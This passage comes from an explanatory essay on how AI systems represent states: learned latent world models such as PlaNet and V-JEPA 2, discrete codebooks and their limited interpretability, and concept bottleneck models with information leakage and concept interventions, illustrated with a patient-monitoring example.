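zₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)

The function f is a recurrent network, which updates its memory h from the previous state and action. The sign ~ means the model draws z at random from a distribution that depends on h. Two more networks predict the image and the reward from h and z.

While the patient is behind the closed bathroom door, the memory h can store the fact that he went in, and the distribution of z covers what he may be doing there. When a new observation o arrives, the encoder replaces p(zₜ | hₜ) with q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ), which also takes the observation into account. This is much like the belief update with tables A and B, except that training determined what the numbers mean.

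For each time step, training tries to increase

ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ]

The first term is high when the state allows an accurate reconstruction of the image. KL measures how far apart two distributions are, so the model is penalized whenever the observation requires a large correction to its forecast.

Hafner and colleagues built an agent called PlaNet, which takes camera images of 64 by 64 pixels as input and has 200 numbers in h and 30 in z. To choose an action, PlaNet tries 1,000 sequences of 12 actions in its latent space, keeps the best 100, samples new sequences around them and repeats this ten times, without generating any images. It then takes one action and plans again.

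"Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels" tests PlaNet on six simulated control tasks. It compares PlaNet with the same search run on the true simulator, whose state consists of physical quantities and whose transition rule is exact. It also compares PlaNet with D4PG, which learns from images without a world model and was trained on 100,000 episodes, while PlaNet was trained on 1,000.

| Task | PlaNet | Same search, true simulator | D4PG |
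|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 821 | 850 | 862 |
| Reach a target | 832 | 964 | 967 |
| Run (cheetah) | 662 | 656 | 524 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 700 | 825 | 985 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 930 | 993 | 980 |
| Walk | 951 | 994 | 968 |

The middle column gives a rough idea of how much performance is lost by using a learned state instead of perfect knowledge of the physical one. The loss was zero for the cheetah and about 15% for the finger, which is impressive given that the agent had to infer the state from small images.

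Both parts of the state were necessary. A purely random state made it hard to retain information over many steps, and without the random part the agent didn't learn at all. The first three Dreamer agents kept both parts but trained a policy on imagined sequences instead of searching at every step. In DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, z consists of learned discrete codes, so their states are not purely continuous. Dreamer 4 returned to continuous vectors and replaced the recurrent state-space model with a transformer, the type of network used in most language models.

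The vectors can be useful outside the world model too. Hafner and colleagues trained agents to imitate recorded Minecraft players, and starting from Dreamer 4's internal representations worked better than starting from the general-purpose model Gemma 3 or training from scratch. The full Dreamer 4 agent also outperformed VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, while using a hundredth as much data.

### Predicting the next vector instead of the next image

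A model trained to reconstruct images has to predict details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. A joint-embedding predictive architecture avoids this by predicting only a vector that represents the missing or future input. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained a billion-parameter encoder this way on more than a million hours of internet video.

During training, they hid patches of each video. The encoder processed the visible patches, and a predictor estimated the vectors of the hidden ones. The error was

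‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the video with patches missing, y is the whole video, Δ marks where the hidden patches were, and the double bars with a 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences. E is the encoder and P is the predictor. Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that the error doesn't change directly, which helps to prevent collapse.

The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to forecast the next frame's vectors after an action. The encoder turns each frame into a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, or about 360,000 numbers in total. That is more than the roughly 197,000 colour values in the frame, so a latent state isn't necessarily compact. Along with these learned vectors, which describe the scene, the predictor receives seven human-defined numbers for the position and orientation of the robot's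 hand and the state of its gripper.

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns that picture into a goal vector z_g, and the planner looks for the actions a that minimise

‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where s is the hand's present state and z is the vector of the current frame. The robot carries out one action, takes a new picture and plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, each with one ordinary camera. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour. Across both laboratories, V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials, and Octo did so in 15%. For a box, the rates were 65% and 10%. When the task was only to grasp the box, the rates were 25% and 0%.

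In one of the laboratories, they also compared it with Cosmos, a model that generates video, using the same planning method and graphics card. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

| | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Candidates per round of search | 800 | 80 |
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
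| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many candidates in a fifteenth of the time, which makes it about 150 times faster per candidate. At four minutes per action, a full pick-and-place attempt with Cosmos takes more than an hour. Cosmos's smaller search may explain some of its failures, and the researchers knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. Cosmos also works on compressed vectors internally. The result is good evidence for predicting vectors rather than video, but it doesn't show how V-JEPA 2 would compare with a planner that uses labelled states.

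People also did some of the planning for pick-and-place tasks by supplying pictures of two intermediate goals (the object in the gripper, then near its destination). The system switched between these goals after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Plans over long horizons remained unreliable because errors accumulated from one prediction to the next.

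### Results from 2026

Newer work has reduced several of these problems. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) extended the training error from the hidden patches to the visible ones as well. The encoder then gave similar vectors to similar parts of objects, such as the heads of different dogs, without any labels. When a linear formula used the vectors to identify what each pixel showed, its score rose from 22.2 to 33.8 out of 100. Accuracy at recognising actions fell from 72.8% to 62.5%, but applying the error at several layers of the network recovered most of that drop. Training choices like these strongly affect what a latent space contains, even when nobody writes a list of states.

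With the new encoder, the robot grasped a cup in 70% of trials, up from the original 60%. It succeeded in 80% when it planned eight steps ahead, which took 14 seconds per action. With ten trials, these gains amount to one or two more successful grasps. The speed gain in navigation is more convincing. The system planned a two-second path in 10.6 seconds instead of 103.2, with about the same error as an earlier model, though this is still too slow for a moving robot.

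Smaller models can plan faster. *LeWorldModel* has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image encoder. Maes and colleagues found that their model did better than DINO-WM at pushing a block and reaching a target, slightly worse at moving a cube, and worse at the easiest task, moving between two rooms. They suspect that the two-room environment has too little variety for its representations to spread evenly in all directions across a 192-dimensional latent space.

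*Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) addresses the build-up of errors by training the predictor to directly output the vector that follows a whole series of actions. In the paper's tests, planning time fell from about 33.7 to 16.1 seconds and average success across several tasks rose.

Other researchers use these vectors inside robot policies. In *JEPA-VLA* (2026), adding V-JEPA 2's vectors to a policy that follows written instructions raised its success rate by 7.4% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. *JEPA-ICL* (2026) lets a person show the task in a video instead of supplying goal pictures. After pretraining on 15 tasks, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts at those tasks, 12 points more than with the next best method. The two methods tied on a score that gives partial credit, so JEPA-ICL's advantage was in completing whole tasks.

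### Sutton's argument from computing power

The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) makes the broadest case for learned states in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that researchers often build their own knowledge into a system, and that this helps at first. But as computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, above all search and learning, eventually overtake hand-built knowledge, which doesn't improve with added computation.

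His examples come from 70 years of research. In 1997, a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later beat the statistical models. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other shapes.

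This history is a good reason to doubt that a list of states written today will remain the best basis for a system with far more data and computation. The Pong results fit the same pattern, since learned methods started behind and ended well ahead.

Sutton's examples support learned states less directly than people sometimes assume. A chess program searches over positions of named pieces, so its states are clearly human-labelled. The statistical speech models he praises were hidden Markov models, which have discrete states. His argument is about whether a system's performance depends on human knowledge or on computation, and it doesn't favour continuous states as such.

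It also assumes that enough data and computation will become available. A single patient can't supply millions of examples. Pretraining on other people's data may help, much as pretraining on internet video meant V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot data.

Sutton judges methods only by performance. He doesn't discuss whether anyone can check what a system represents or find out why it failed. A hospital could accept everything he says about performance and still choose a weaker system that its staff can examine.

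### Checking a vector

The main objection to this approach is that an operator can't check a vector. If V-JEPA 2 knocks over a cup, the operator can see from its log that the chosen action had the smallest predicted distance to the goal. That distance is the sum of about 360,000 differences, none of which has a label such as "the cup is too far left". In the labelled patient system, the daughter could dispute the entry for a raised voice and the auditor could change it. A latent version has no such entry, so the designers would have to collect recordings of her father talking loudly and retrain the system, without knowing exactly what else the retraining changed.

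In their survey of world models, Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of 163 papers describing a working model offered a way to query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model ran. Most of those papers concern models that generate video or three-dimensional scenes, so the figure reflects neglect across the field more than a weakness specific to latent states.

Defenders of learned latent spaces reply that people can decode a vector or translate it into words. PlaNet includes a network that turns its state into an image, though the planner doesn't use it. For *LeWorldModel*, Maes and colleagues trained a decoder after training the model, and it recovered the overall scene from 192 numbers. Linear formulas can extract particular quantities, and newer methods translate internal vectors into sentences.

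This reply refutes the claim that vectors are unreadable in principle, but it doesn't yet give an operator a dependable check. The pictures decoded from *LeWorldModel*'s vectors lacked fine details such as the angle of the robot's hand, and an observer can't tell from a picture whether the vector lacked that detail or the decoder failed to recover it. A decoder can also add a plausible detail that the vector doesn't contain.

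Fitting a formula for distress requires examples that somebody has labelled as distressed or calm. The designers of a latent system can therefore postpone defining distress, but they can't avoid it if they want to check for it. Postponing the definition lets the system also use distinctions that nobody has named.

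## Discrete codes that a network learns for itself

A third position is to keep the finite list of states but have the network learn what each state stands for during training. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu argue that discrete states suit many kinds of data, such as language, which consists of separate words, and speech, which people write down as a sequence of symbols. They also expect discrete states to suit reasoning of the form "if it rains, I will use an umbrella".

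Discrete states can make prediction easier too. Suppose the patient leaves the bedroom and is equally likely to go to the kitchen or the bathroom. A network that predicts a single vector and minimises squared error does best by predicting the midpoint between the two outcomes, which may not correspond to any room. If it predicts codes instead, it can give each outcome a probability of 0.5. A continuous model can do the same only if it predicts a distribution with two peaks.

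### Rounding to the nearest code

The usual method is vector quantization. The system replaces the encoder's output z with the nearest codebook vector e, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the input from e alone.

For example, take a codebook of four vectors with two numbers each, and let the encoder's output be (3.6, 1.8).

| Code | Codebook vector | Squared distance from (3.6, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
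| 1 | (1, 1) | 7.4 |
| 2 | (4, 1) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (1, 5) | 17.0 |
| 4 | (5, 4) | 6.8 |

Code 2 is nearest, so the decoder receives (4, 1) and the log needs only the number 2.

Rounding makes training harder. A tiny change in z usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the reconstruction doesn't change and can't be used to work out how to improve the encoder. The standard solution, the straight-through estimator, ignores the rounding step when working backwards from the error. The training program calculates how the error depends on the vector the decoder received, then applies the result to the encoder's vector as if the two vectors were the same.

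Suppose the error would rise by 0.5 for each unit added to the first number in (4, 1) and fall by 1 for each unit added to the second. With a step size of 0.1, the program then pushes the encoder's output from (3.6, 1.8) towards (3.55, 1.9). This is an approximation, because the slopes are those at (4, 1), not at (3.6, 1.8). *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting estimates as biased but effective.

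The codebook needs training as well, and the copied slopes don't reach it. The full loss therefore has two more terms:

loss = reconstruction error + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β × ‖z − sg[e]‖²

The symbol sg means that the program treats the bracketed expression as a constant. The second term moves the code towards the encoder's output, here from (4, 1) to (3.92, 1.16). The third term pulls the encoder's output towards the code, so that the output doesn't drift away faster than the code can follow. With β = 0.25, the value that van den Oord and colleagues used, this term shortens the encoder's move, which now ends at (3.57, 1.86). Over many examples, each code comes to summarise a cluster of encoder outputs, which *Generative Models* (2026) describes as the aim. If enough updates move an input's encoder output in the same direction, the input can also be assigned to a different code.

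Real systems use many codes per input. Van den Oord and colleagues represented a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels as a 32 by 32 grid of codes from a codebook of 512. This reduced the number of bits by a factor of about 43, and the reconstructions were only slightly blurrier than the originals. In a separate test on small photographs, their model needed 4.67 bits per colour value, compared with 4.51 for a similar model with continuous latents, so rounding made the result only slightly worse.

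On speech, the codes preserved the words but altered the intonation. That would be a serious fault in the patient system, where a distressed voice may differ from a calm one mainly in tone.

### Fixed grids and categorical variables

Learned codebooks often leave most of their codes unused. A code that is never the nearest one to an encoder output gets no updates, so it tends to stay unused. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, found that ordinary vector quantization couldn't use more than about 1,000 codes, even when the codebook was much larger. In another test, they switched off a procedure that replaces unused codes by splitting popular ones, and the share of codes in use fell from 99% to 0.78%, or about 32 of 4,096.

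Their alternative uses no learned codebook. The encoder outputs a few numbers, usually fewer than ten. A function squeezes each number into a fixed range, and the system rounds the result to the nearest whole number. If there are three numbers and each can round to −1, 0 or 1, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible codes. For example, an output of (0.2, −1.5, 0.9) becomes (0.20, −0.91, 0.72) after squeezing and (0, −1, 1) after rounding.

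In finite scalar quantization, people fix a grid of codes before training begins, but training decides what each code stands for. An image generator that used 1,000 of these codes scored 4.53 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 4.51 when it used a learned codebook. All of the grid's codes were used, compared with 81% of the learned codebook's. On other tasks, the fixed grid was usually slightly worse. A network can therefore do nearly as well with a fixed grid as with codes it has positioned itself, because the encoder and decoder can adapt to the grid.

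DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 use categorical latents, which have no codebook lookup. In DreamerV2, the random part of the state consists of 32 variables, each of which takes one of 32 values. In *DreamingV2* (2022), which uses the same format, the network outputs a 32 by 32 table of probabilities, draws one value for each variable, and represents each value as a one-hot vector, a list of 31 zeros and a single 1.

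Each of the 32 variables takes one of 32 values, or 5 bits, so together they can hold at most 160 bits. The patient system's 24 labelled states can hold at most 4.6 bits. The 32 variables have 32³² possible combinations, or about 10⁴⁸, so a discrete state space can be far too large for anyone to list.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, lists the switch from continuous to categorical latents among the changes that helped. A larger number of binary latents did worse than the categorical ones. The paper offers some hypotheses about why categorical latents helped, but states that the reason is unknown.

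### Comparisons with continuous latents

Switching from continuous vectors to discrete codes often changes three things at once. The state becomes discrete, the training loss changes from a distance between vectors to a classification error, and the model may sample its next state at random instead of predicting a single one. An experiment has to separate these changes to show that discreteness caused an improvement.

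Meyer, White and Machado (2023) come fairly close to doing this in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. In their small grid worlds, an agent has to reach a green square, sometimes by finding a gap in a wall or by picking up a key and opening a door. They first trained encoders on a million steps of random movement, then froze them and trained a separate network to predict the next latent state. To test a model, they ran it forward for 30 steps and compared how often the simulated agent and the real one ended up in each place.

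In an empty room, discrete and continuous states worked equally well. In the harder worlds, models with discrete states were more accurate, mainly on events that were rare in the training data. For instance, the simulated agents in the continuous models seldom got through the gap in the wall. Discrete states helped a small prediction network model more of its world, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers made the network large enough.

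The models used the same method for sampling among possible outcomes, so randomness doesn't explain the difference. Training the discrete model on squared error instead of classification error barely changed its accuracy.

Meyer and colleagues then took codes from a single encoder and wrote them either as codebook vectors or as one-hot vectors. Both versions are discrete and contain the same information, yet the one-hot version was far more accurate. They conclude that the benefit probably comes from the sparse, binary format rather than from discreteness. This is the paper's most informative result because it shows that the format of information can affect how easily a network uses it.

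Another experiment tested how well agents adapt to change. The researchers moved the walls and objects every 40,000 steps in the wall world and every 100,000 in the door world. The table shows the average reward per layout, with 95% confidence intervals. The sparse continuous states are vectors of mostly zeros.

| State | Wall world | Door world |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward alone | 28 ± 5 | 14 ± 2 |
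| Continuous | 382 ± 33 | 866 ± 94 |
| Sparse continuous | 574 ± 57 | 1,033 ± 130 |
| Discrete, one-hot | 674 ± 21 | 1,324 ± 64 |

Sparse continuous states achieved about two-thirds of the discrete states' gain over ordinary continuous ones in the wall world, and over a third in the door world. This supports the view that sparseness accounts for much of that gain. The discrete encoder was slower to train at first, and the agents in this test began learning to act only after their encoders had caught up. Grid worlds may also favour discrete states, since everything in them already sits in a separate cell.

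Learned codes can also work in continuous control, where an action is a quantity such as the force on a joint. An agent that plans over codebook states performs competitively there with DreamerV3 and with TD-MPC2, whose latent states are continuous. Codebook vectors worked better than one-hot vectors in this setting, the reverse of the grid-world result. One plausible reason is that one-hot vectors are all equally far apart, while codebook vectors can keep a joint angle of 20 degrees closer to 21 than to 90. The best way to represent a code probably depends on whether closeness between values matters in the task.

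### Whether people can read the codes

In theory, discrete states may be easier to read than continuous ones. Features in a continuous latent space spread across many numbers partly because the space can rotate freely. Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*, point out that a grid matches itself only after certain rotations, such as a quarter turn. A point's nearest neighbours on a grid also lie along the axes, while its diagonal neighbours are at least 1.4 times as far away. Training tends to place similar inputs close together, which on a grid favours giving each feature its own axis.

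They trained 50 networks of each kind on simple images that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The continuous latent spaces came out rotated relative to these two positions, and the discrete ones generally lined up with them better. But they had modified their network to arrange the values of each variable in order along a line. Ordinary codes have no such order, so code 317 isn't between 316 and 318 in any useful sense.

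There is also some evidence that the speech codes are readable. Van den Oord and colleagues matched each of the 128 codes to whichever of 41 speech sounds it most often accompanied. The matched sound was correct 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes. The network had learned something close to speech sounds without labels, although the researchers needed labelled recordings to discover this.

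Evidence from agents is less encouraging. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) examined an IRIS agent with 512 codes in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They recorded 127,434 steps of play and used Grad-CAM to estimate which parts of the image most influenced each code. Then they cut out those parts and used a pretrained vision network to measure how similar each code's cut-outs were to one another.

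About 90% of the influence maps were blank, so the researchers dropped them. That left 205,231 maps covering 477 codes. For most codes, the cut-outs were hardly more alike than cut-outs chosen at random. Only a few codes, including ones for stone, grass and water, were fairly consistent, and even these had exceptions. Some codes had several distinct clusters of cut-outs, which suggests that one code can stand for different things.

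The researchers also checked whether pairs of codes had a clearer meaning than single ones. The two most frequent pairs were very consistent, but each appeared in only about 0.1% of observations, and one pair came entirely from a single episode.

Eaton and colleagues think this happens because the network only has to reconstruct the whole image from all of its codes together, so it doesn't have to give each object its own code. That explanation is convincing, but their measurements probably understate how consistent the codes are. Blank maps give no information about what a code represents, and the vision network was trained on photographs, so it may measure similarity between small pieces of a video game poorly.

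Other studies reached similar conclusions by different methods. In *On Learning Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu (2025) changed individual IRIS codes in Atari games and looked at the reconstructed images. Changing one code usually affected several places in the image, the effect could depend on the other codes, and it typically took several codes to change one property of an object. Mentzer and colleagues worked with ordinary images and found no evidence that a particular code stood for a fixed visual concept, whether they used a learned codebook or a fixed grid.

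These findings are compatible with the earlier result that simple formulas can recover object positions from IRIS's tokens in Breakout and Pong. The codes taken together contain the positions, but a person can't read a position from a single code, since rounding a distributed representation can leave it just as distributed.

### A codebook added to V-JEPA 2

Researchers can also add a codebook to a continuous model that has already been trained. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a codebook of eight symbols on its vectors for 48 short videos of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching. Because the encoder couldn't change, any link between symbols and activities had to come from information already in its vectors. Liu then tested whether pairs of activities produced different mixtures of symbols.

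All three pairs differed, with p-values of about 0.0001 or less, but the differences were small. Five of the codebook's eight symbols appeared, and symbol 5 was the most common for every activity. It accounted for nearly all of the archery, about 90% of the bowling and about 70% of the marching. The symbols carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about which activity a video showed, compared with 1 bit for a symbol that perfectly separated two equally common activities.

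Even these figures are probably too favourable. Liu acknowledges that the tests treated the 1,568 patches of each video as independent observations, although there were only nine or ten videos per activity. If each video counts as one observation, the difference between archery and bowling is roughly one video, which could easily be chance. The activities also had different backgrounds, such as an outdoor range and an indoor bowling lane, so even a real difference might reflect the background rather than the movement.

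The experiment is more useful as a demonstration of method than as evidence about V-JEPA 2. Giving two videos the same symbol implies that they are alike in some respect, which ordinary statistics can test. Liu notes that a symbol such as the number 5 has no meaning of its own, so researchers have to work out what it represents by checking which conditions produce it.

### Code 317 in the patient's log

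Suppose the patient system uses a single codebook of 512 entries and logs code 317 forty times in a month. An auditor can compare all forty occasions with a nurse's notes. If the nurse recorded distress on 32 of them, the auditor can propose that code 317 usually means distress, test this on the next month's records and look into the eight exceptions. The auditor can also check whether the system called the carer each time. If the system logged continuous vectors instead, the same vector might never occur twice, so the auditor would first have to decide how close two vectors must be to count as the same state.

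Matching codes to notes works only if states recur. In a system like DreamerV2, with about 10⁴⁸ possible combinations, a complete state may never appear twice, and the auditor can count only the values of single variables, which may mean little by themselves. The codes can also change meaning when the designers retrain the network. Nothing in the training ties code 317 to distress, so the new version might use it for a sleeping patient, and the auditor would have to match the codes to notes again.

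## Learned networks that must pass through labelled concepts

Designers can choose the names first and train a network to use them, so that an auditor doesn't have to work out afterwards what code 317 in a log stands for. The best-known design of this kind is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One part of the network scores a list of concepts, which are properties that people can name and recognise, and a second part makes the prediction from those scores. The patient system might score "restless", "raised voice" and "in the bathroom" from its sensor readings, then use those scores to decide whether to call the carer.

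Training still finds the patterns in the raw data, and people control the vocabulary of concepts. However, a concept's score can contain more information than its name suggests.

### From input to concepts to prediction

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the design as two functions:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, such as a photograph of a bird. The function g turns it into concept scores ĉ, and f turns the scores into a prediction ŷ, such as a probability for each species. In the simplest version, every score is a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 for "black wings" means the network estimates a 90% probability that the bird has black wings.

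Training needs examples labelled with both the correct answer and the correct concepts. Experts can supply the concept labels (radiologists' notes are one source), or software can generate them. Two losses measure the network's errors. The task loss is high when the network predicts the wrong species, and the concept loss is high when a concept score is far from its label. Both are usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. For a bird with black wings, a score of 0.9 for that concept gives a concept loss of 0.11, and a score of 0.5 gives 0.69.

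Engineers can combine the two losses in three ways:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concept labels. The function f doesn't see g's scores until the two are joined.
- Sequential training fits g first, freezes it, and then fits f to g's scores.
- Joint training fits both at once, on the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is a weight.

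The design also lets people correct the network while it is in use. If the patient system scores "raised voice" at 0.9 because of a television, a nurse can set the score to 0 and let f recompute the decision. This is called an intervention on a concept, and it can also serve as a hint, as when a radiologist tells the network about a bone spur before the network processes an X-ray. Researchers call a model intervenable if its predictions improve as people correct more of its concepts. This test is useful because a network could score concepts accurately but use those scores poorly in its predictions.

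### A wing-colour score that reveals the species

Suppose two equally common species both have black wings. The network gives every bird of the first species a wing score of 0.91 and every bird of the second a score of 0.93. A person reads both scores as "black". The function f can still use the gap, for example by computing

log-odds of the second species = 500 × (score − 0.92)

This gives −5 for the first species and +5 for the second, or probabilities of 0.7% and 99.3%. The network now separates the species almost perfectly by "wing colour", even though both have the same wing colour.

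This is leakage: the score carries information that goes beyond what its label says. Mutual information, written I(A; B), makes the definition exact. It is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The true label is "black" for both species, so it carries 0 bits about which of the two a bird belongs to, while the score carries 1 bit. In general, a concept's score Ĉᵢ leaks information about the task Y when

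I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where Cᵢ is the true label. A score can also leak information about another concept, when I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). If only the second species has a hooked beak, the wing score also reveals the shape of the beak.

Joint training rewards this leakage. If g gave both species 0.93, the concept loss would be 0.073 per bird. Lowering the first species' value to 0.91 raises the average concept loss by only about 0.01, but it lets f cut its task loss from 0.69, the loss from guessing between two species, to 0.007. Leakage therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 60. Independent training doesn't reward leakage, because f learns from labels of exactly 0 or 1 and never learns to use the gap between 0.91 and 0.93. As a result, f can't tell the two species apart unless another concept on the list separates them.

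### Adding a constraint on what a score may contain

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual training objective causes the problem. The concept loss requires each internal value to encode its concept but does not prevent it from encoding other information. In the worst case, the value behind "black wings" could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the objective.

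Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. A score of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite internal value, so engineers usually set a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of the values the network has produced. In the bird example, that percentile falls among the values for the second species. A person who confirmed that a bird has black wings would also unknowingly mark the bird as the second species.

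Almudévar and colleagues add a third term to the loss that penalises I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that the internal value Zⱼ carries about the input X once the concept's label is known. Under their assumptions, this term reduces to the squared distance between the value and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The encoder adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

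The scores 0.91 and 0.93 come from internal values of 2.31 and 2.59, which the network squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. The new term pulls both values towards 3. Even if the gap between them stayed the same, the noise would mostly hide it, and a predictor given one noisy value would identify the right species only about 55% of the time. Corrections also become simpler, because a person only has to set the value to 3 or −3.

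This is a real bottleneck, and the diagnosis behind it seems right. But it makes the network depend much more on the list of concepts, because information that the list omits can no longer pass through.

### What a missing concept costs

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the list of concepts is nearly always incomplete. A network whose list of animal concepts lacks "scales" will do badly on reptiles, however well it predicts the other concepts. Formally, a list C is complete if I(Y; X | C), the information the input X adds about the answer Y once the concepts are known, is close to zero. Concept labels are expensive, and people can't foresee every concept that a later task will need. Software can propose concepts automatically, but models that use such lists still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks.

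On this view, designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that an unlabelled part of the representation, R, holds the information in the input X that helps predict the target Y but is missing from the concepts C, so I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The second, localisation, is that everything a concept contributes to the prediction is in the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting that concept. Correcting "black wings" then changes the information about wings without changing the rest.

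To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term, L_int, which is the task loss after every concept has been set to its true value. It trains f to work well with corrected concepts alongside the unlabelled information. In one type of model, it lengthened training by about 10%. L_int targets sufficiency directly but not localisation, which is too hard to optimise for most networks. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow anyway, because networks tend to settle on simple solutions and reusing the corrected value is simpler than storing the same concept twice.

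One experiment gives that hypothesis some support. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned a concept to each of 22 internal numbers in an ordinary network with no concept loss, and set those numbers to the concepts' true values during training. The numbers came to track their concepts fairly well, with an average score of 80.8%, where guessing scores 50%. Setting them by hand also improved the network's predictions. So training a network to respond to corrections can make an internal number represent a named concept, even when no loss compares the number with the concept's label.

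The main experiment used CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with only 22 concepts. The strict model, trained independently, identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A second model, trained with L_int, had the same 22 scores plus a residual channel of 500 unlabelled numbers, and identified 73.3%. Its concept scores were almost as accurate (93.7% against 93.9% on the same scale).

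The second model also responded better to corrections. After several, it was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts corrected. This depended on the L_int term, without which a model with a large residual channel barely improved as its concepts were corrected.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the residual model trained with L_int shared 4.31 of the five with the strict model, nearly as many as the 4.45 shared by two separately trained strict models. The residual model trained without L_int shared only 2.01. With L_int, the concepts therefore remained important to the residual model.

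However, the overlap doesn't show how much the other 517 inputs contributed together. The 26 extra points of accuracy had to come from information outside the 22 labels, so for many birds, a person who read only the concept scores couldn't tell why the network chose that species. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that the strict model explains no more and makes many more mistakes. That is a good answer if those are the only two options, but here people could also have added to the list, because CUB comes with 312 labelled properties and the experiment withheld most of them. A strict model's poor accuracy would at least have shown them that the list was incomplete.

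Espinosa Zarlenga also calls most claims that leakage reduces interpretability unfalsifiable, because critics rarely say how they would measure the loss. Barbiero and colleagues' test could measure it by counting how often people correctly predict the model's answer from the concept scores alone. A model whose answer often depends on 500 unnamed numbers would probably do worse on that test than one would expect from its intervention results.

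### Corrections that make predictions worse

The experiments with L_int mainly measured average results as people corrected more concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied what can happen when only some concepts have been corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, so it partly revises the earlier argument.

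A correction can do harm when the residual channel has learned to compensate for a concept's errors. Suppose the patient system estimates the severity of an episode as

severity = 5 × distress score + residual

and the true severity is 5. The network tends to underrate quiet distress and gives it a score of 0.2, which contributes only 1. During training, the residual channel has learned to supply the missing 4 for such patients, so the estimate is right. A nurse then corrects the distress score to 1. The residual stays at 4 and the estimate jumps to 9. The nurse was right about the patient and made the prediction worse.

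Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can raise the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount even under the two conditions for benign leakage, with localisation holding exactly and sufficiency holding as closely as anyone likes. L_int helps once every concept has its true value, but a nurse or doctor will usually correct only two or three.

They tested this on CUB with 80 lists of 50 concepts. For each list they trained models with a residual channel, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts slightly lowered the average loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss rose above its uncorrected level at least once along the way.

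Their remedy, L_mono, penalises any rise in the loss when one more concept is corrected:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the next correction − loss before it)

Adding this term cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average size of the worst rise from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy was almost unchanged (78.1%, compared with 78.2% for L_int alone).

These rises are small, so they don't show that corrections usually do serious damage. They are also averages over all the birds, which can hide larger errors on individual birds. The random orders also limit the result, because experts choose what to correct and some of the random combinations would never occur in a real bird. Still, harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what mattered, which is when designers most need a residual channel. A hospital that let nurses correct the patient system would have to test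 the corrections that nurses actually make.

### Labelling a trillion words of text

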